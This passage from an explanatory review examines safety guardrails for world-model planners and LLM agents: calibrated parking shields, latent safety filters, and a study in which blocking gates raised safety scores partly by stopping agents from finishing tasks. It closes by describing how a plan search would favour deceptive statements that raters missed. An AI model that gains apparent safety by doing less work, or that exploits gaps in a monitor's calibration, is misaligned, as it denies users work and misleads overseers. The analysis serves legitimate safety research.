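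This is the best result so far for a guardrail on a JEPA planner. It also shows that safety and performance don't always conflict, since preventing collisions let more manoeuvres finish. But 288 trials without a violation are still consistent with a true violation rate of about 1%, which would be far too high for a vehicle that parks near people every day.

The mathematical guarantee covers only a plan that the vehicle carries out to the end without replanning, whereas the vehicle in the tests replanned every 0.2 seconds. A 25-second manoeuvre involves about 125 plans, and with a failure chance of up to 5% for each, nothing is guaranteed about the whole manoeuvre. The guarantee also assumes that the network has marked the unsafe areas correctly and that the obstacles don't move.

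The optimiser's curse is another problem for the shield. The recorded trips followed actions chosen by experts and existing controllers, but the shield is applied to plans that a search has selected. In the car setting, the planner samples 192 plans in each of seven rounds, or 1,344 in all. Even if the 5% failure rate held for every plan, about 67 would have errors larger than the margin, and the search could favour those that look good because of the error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold for all candidates at once and that the selected plan has to resemble the recorded ones. The tests suggest that the selected plans were similar enough for parking.

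### Latent safety filters and guarantees

Converting latent states to positions is practical for a car, but no short list of numbers describes a rope. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) therefore keep the constraint in latent space. They train a classifier on labelled images to separate safe latent states from unsafe ones, and set its threshold with conformal prediction so that it classifies only a small share of unsafe images as safe.

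Their planner then surrounds each predicted latent state with a region large enough to contain the likely errors. These regions form a tube along the plan, and the planner accepts the plan only if the whole tube is safe. To keep the tube from growing too wide, the planner also designs corrections that steer the system back when it drifts. The tube must stay among latent states similar to those in the calibration data.

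The main theorem puts a probability on the tube. If $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure over a plan of $T$ steps, the method allows each step a chance of $\delta/T$. For 5% over 20 steps, that is 0.25% per step. Reaching such a low rate takes at least 399 measured transitions, because with fewer the required rank is higher than the number of errors and the margin becomes infinite. The theorem guarantees that the real latent states stay inside the tube for all $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\delta$, under these conditions:

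- Each prediction error during the plan must behave like a random draw from the same source as the calibration errors.
- The planner's allowance for errors must be large enough for the states the system really visits, not only those in the plan.
- The corrections must work against every disturbance of the allowed size.

The theorem applies only to latent states. Whether a latent state inside the tube is physically safe depends on the classifier and on the labels given to its images.

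Nath and colleagues compared the method with several others on three simulated tasks, using 35 random starts and goals for each. The robot had to keep one joint within a range of angles, carry a cube without raising the gripper above 9 centimetres, or move a rope around an obstacle with two arms. The table gives the share of trials that stayed within the limit.

| Planner | Joint angle | Cube height | Rope |
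|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Latent safety filter | 100% | 0% | 37% |
| Constraint without a tube | 100% | 31% | 69% |
| Constraint with a tube | 100% | 94% | 100% |

The latent safety filter in the second row learns to estimate which latent states still allow the robot to avoid failure, but it has no calibrated margin. It worked perfectly on the joint, failed every time on the cube, and did worse than no constraint at all on the rope. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, who had less reason to tune the filter than their own planner. The real-robot trials in the same paper used the planner without safety constraints, so all the safety figures come from simulation.

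Filters can fail in this way because they depend on the world model, which can be wrong in situations it has never seen. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025) points out that traditional filters account for worst-case disturbances, such as a gust of wind, but not for these errors, so it adds an estimate of the model's uncertainty. *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* builds a similar estimate into the planner itself, which penalises both predicted harm and uncertainty about the prediction, much as MOPO does in training.

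An uncertainty estimate helps only if it is high where the model is wrong. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports limits to such estimates in latent world models, whose imagined futures can also be biased towards high rewards. Conformal margins are more dependable here because they come from measured errors, but their reliability depends on how closely the measurements match the plans.

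*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the filter softer. The agent has a budget of safety cost for each episode. Several critics estimate how much further cost each action will lead to, and the filter uses the highest estimate. If that estimate exceeds the remaining budget by $x$, the filter multiplies the action's probability by $e^{-x}$, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the trolley has a budget of 5 left and is equally likely to choose an aisle with a forecast cost of 3 or a ramp with a forecast cost of 7. The ramp exceeds the budget by 2, so its probability falls from 50% to about 12%.

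This avoids relying on a sharp threshold when the estimates are rough. The filter improved the reward in four of five benchmarks and matched or lowered the average safety cost in all five. But the trolley still takes the ramp one time in eight, which might be acceptable if the harm is scraped paint but would not be if people could be injured.

### Wrong predictions and unlisted hazards

An accident can still happen under any of these guardrails if the model predicts the wrong future or the constraint doesn't cover the harm. For this reason, the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats prediction and evaluation as separate stages.

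The accidents in the parking tests without a margin look like prediction failures, since allowing for larger errors removed them. Hazards missing from the planner's list are harder to find in these experiments, because the same list usually defines what counts as a violation. Younger's two tasks, which both contain vases, happen to illustrate this. Touching a vase is a violation that ends the episode in the crowded task but has no cost in the simpler one, where a robot could knock the vase over in every episode and still have a perfect safety record.

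The survey also distinguishes information that is sufficient for the task from information that is sufficient for safety. A model that has learned to predict reward may represent two situations identically even though they differ in a way that affects which actions are safe. Suppose the trolley's model has learned only what affects delivery times. It may represent a parcel on the floor and a sleeping cat identically if the trolley drives round both. But if the aisle is too narrow to go round, the safe action depends on which one is there.

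Widening the safety margin makes little difference to either of these problems. It keeps the trolley further from the objects listed in the constraint, but it doesn't protect vases that the cost function doesn't penalize. Adding the vase to the list is easy once somebody notices it is missing, but restoring a distinction that the latent state has lost requires retraining the world model.

### Language-model agents with a predictive guardrail

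Developers have also started adding predictive guardrails to language-model agents. Before the agent acts, a second language model, or a separate call to the same one, serves as a world model and predicts whether the action will lead to harm. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested these guardrails on office work with software tools and on simulated household tasks. In one condition, the agent could ask for a prediction and was free to ignore it. In another, a gate checked each eligible action and blocked those rated too risky.

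| Agent's model | Office safety score, no predictions | With blocking | Household tasks done safely, no predictions | With blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

Blocking raised the office score for every model, but in the household it helped only one of the four. It also required processing about six times as much text in the office and three times as much in the household. Optional advice lowered the office score for two models. When Zhao and colleagues tested the predictions separately, several world models missed many more risky cases at longer horizons, even where their overall accuracy held up. Most actions are harmless, so a model can be right most of the time and still miss a large share of the dangerous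 ones.

The most revealing test replaced the predictions with useless ones. When irrelevant text replaced the real explanation, Qwen's office safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while its task score fell by 10.5. When the predictions were reversed, the safety score reached 90.1 and the task score dropped from about 82 to 14. Some of the safety gain therefore came from interrupting the agent rather than from accurate predictions, and an agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule.

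Part of this result doesn't carry over to LeCun's design, because a planner that minimises a cost can't ignore a prediction the way a language model can. The rest carries over because such a planner also needs to predict rare harms well ahead, and it also commits fewer violations when it stands still. Anyone testing a guardrail should therefore report how much work the agent completed and try the same guardrail with deliberately scrambled predictions.

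### From collisions to harm and deception

These experiments are directly relevant to some of the guardrails LeCun has proposed. One is not running people over, which depends mostly on predicted distance. Kim and colleagues show that a planner can respect such a limit in a car park if it has a calibrated margin and a tested way to stop. The obstacles in that car park are stationary, but engineers can measure how people move, including in response to the vehicle, and add those movements to the model.

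Much other harm takes longer to occur than these plans can cover. The plans in the parking tests extend about five or six seconds ahead. A trolley that blocks a fire exit doesn't injure anyone in that time, and a medical assistant that recommends the wrong dose may cause harm over weeks. Planning that far ahead would make the prediction errors much larger, which would require much larger margins. The agent might then find no plan that passes, as in Younger's crowded task, and would need something safe to do instead.

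A car's safe alternative is to brake, but other jobs often have no equivalent. A robot that stops halfway through lifting a patient out of bed has not made the patient safe, and an assistant that doesn't answer a question about a dangerous symptom may mislead the person who asked. The proof for the parking shield applies only if someone has already identified a fallback that is known to be safe.

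Deception is harder still, because the margins depend on measuring what really happened. An engineer can check a trolley's predicted position with a tape measure. To calibrate a constraint against deceiving people, raters have to go through past conversations and mark the deceptive statements. Suppose there are 200 deceptive statements and the raters notice 100. Conformal prediction can set a threshold that would catch about 95 of those 100, but it provides no guarantee for the other 100, which the raters recorded as honest. Those statements deceived the raters too, and a search for plans that pass the constraint would tend to find plans with more statements like them.
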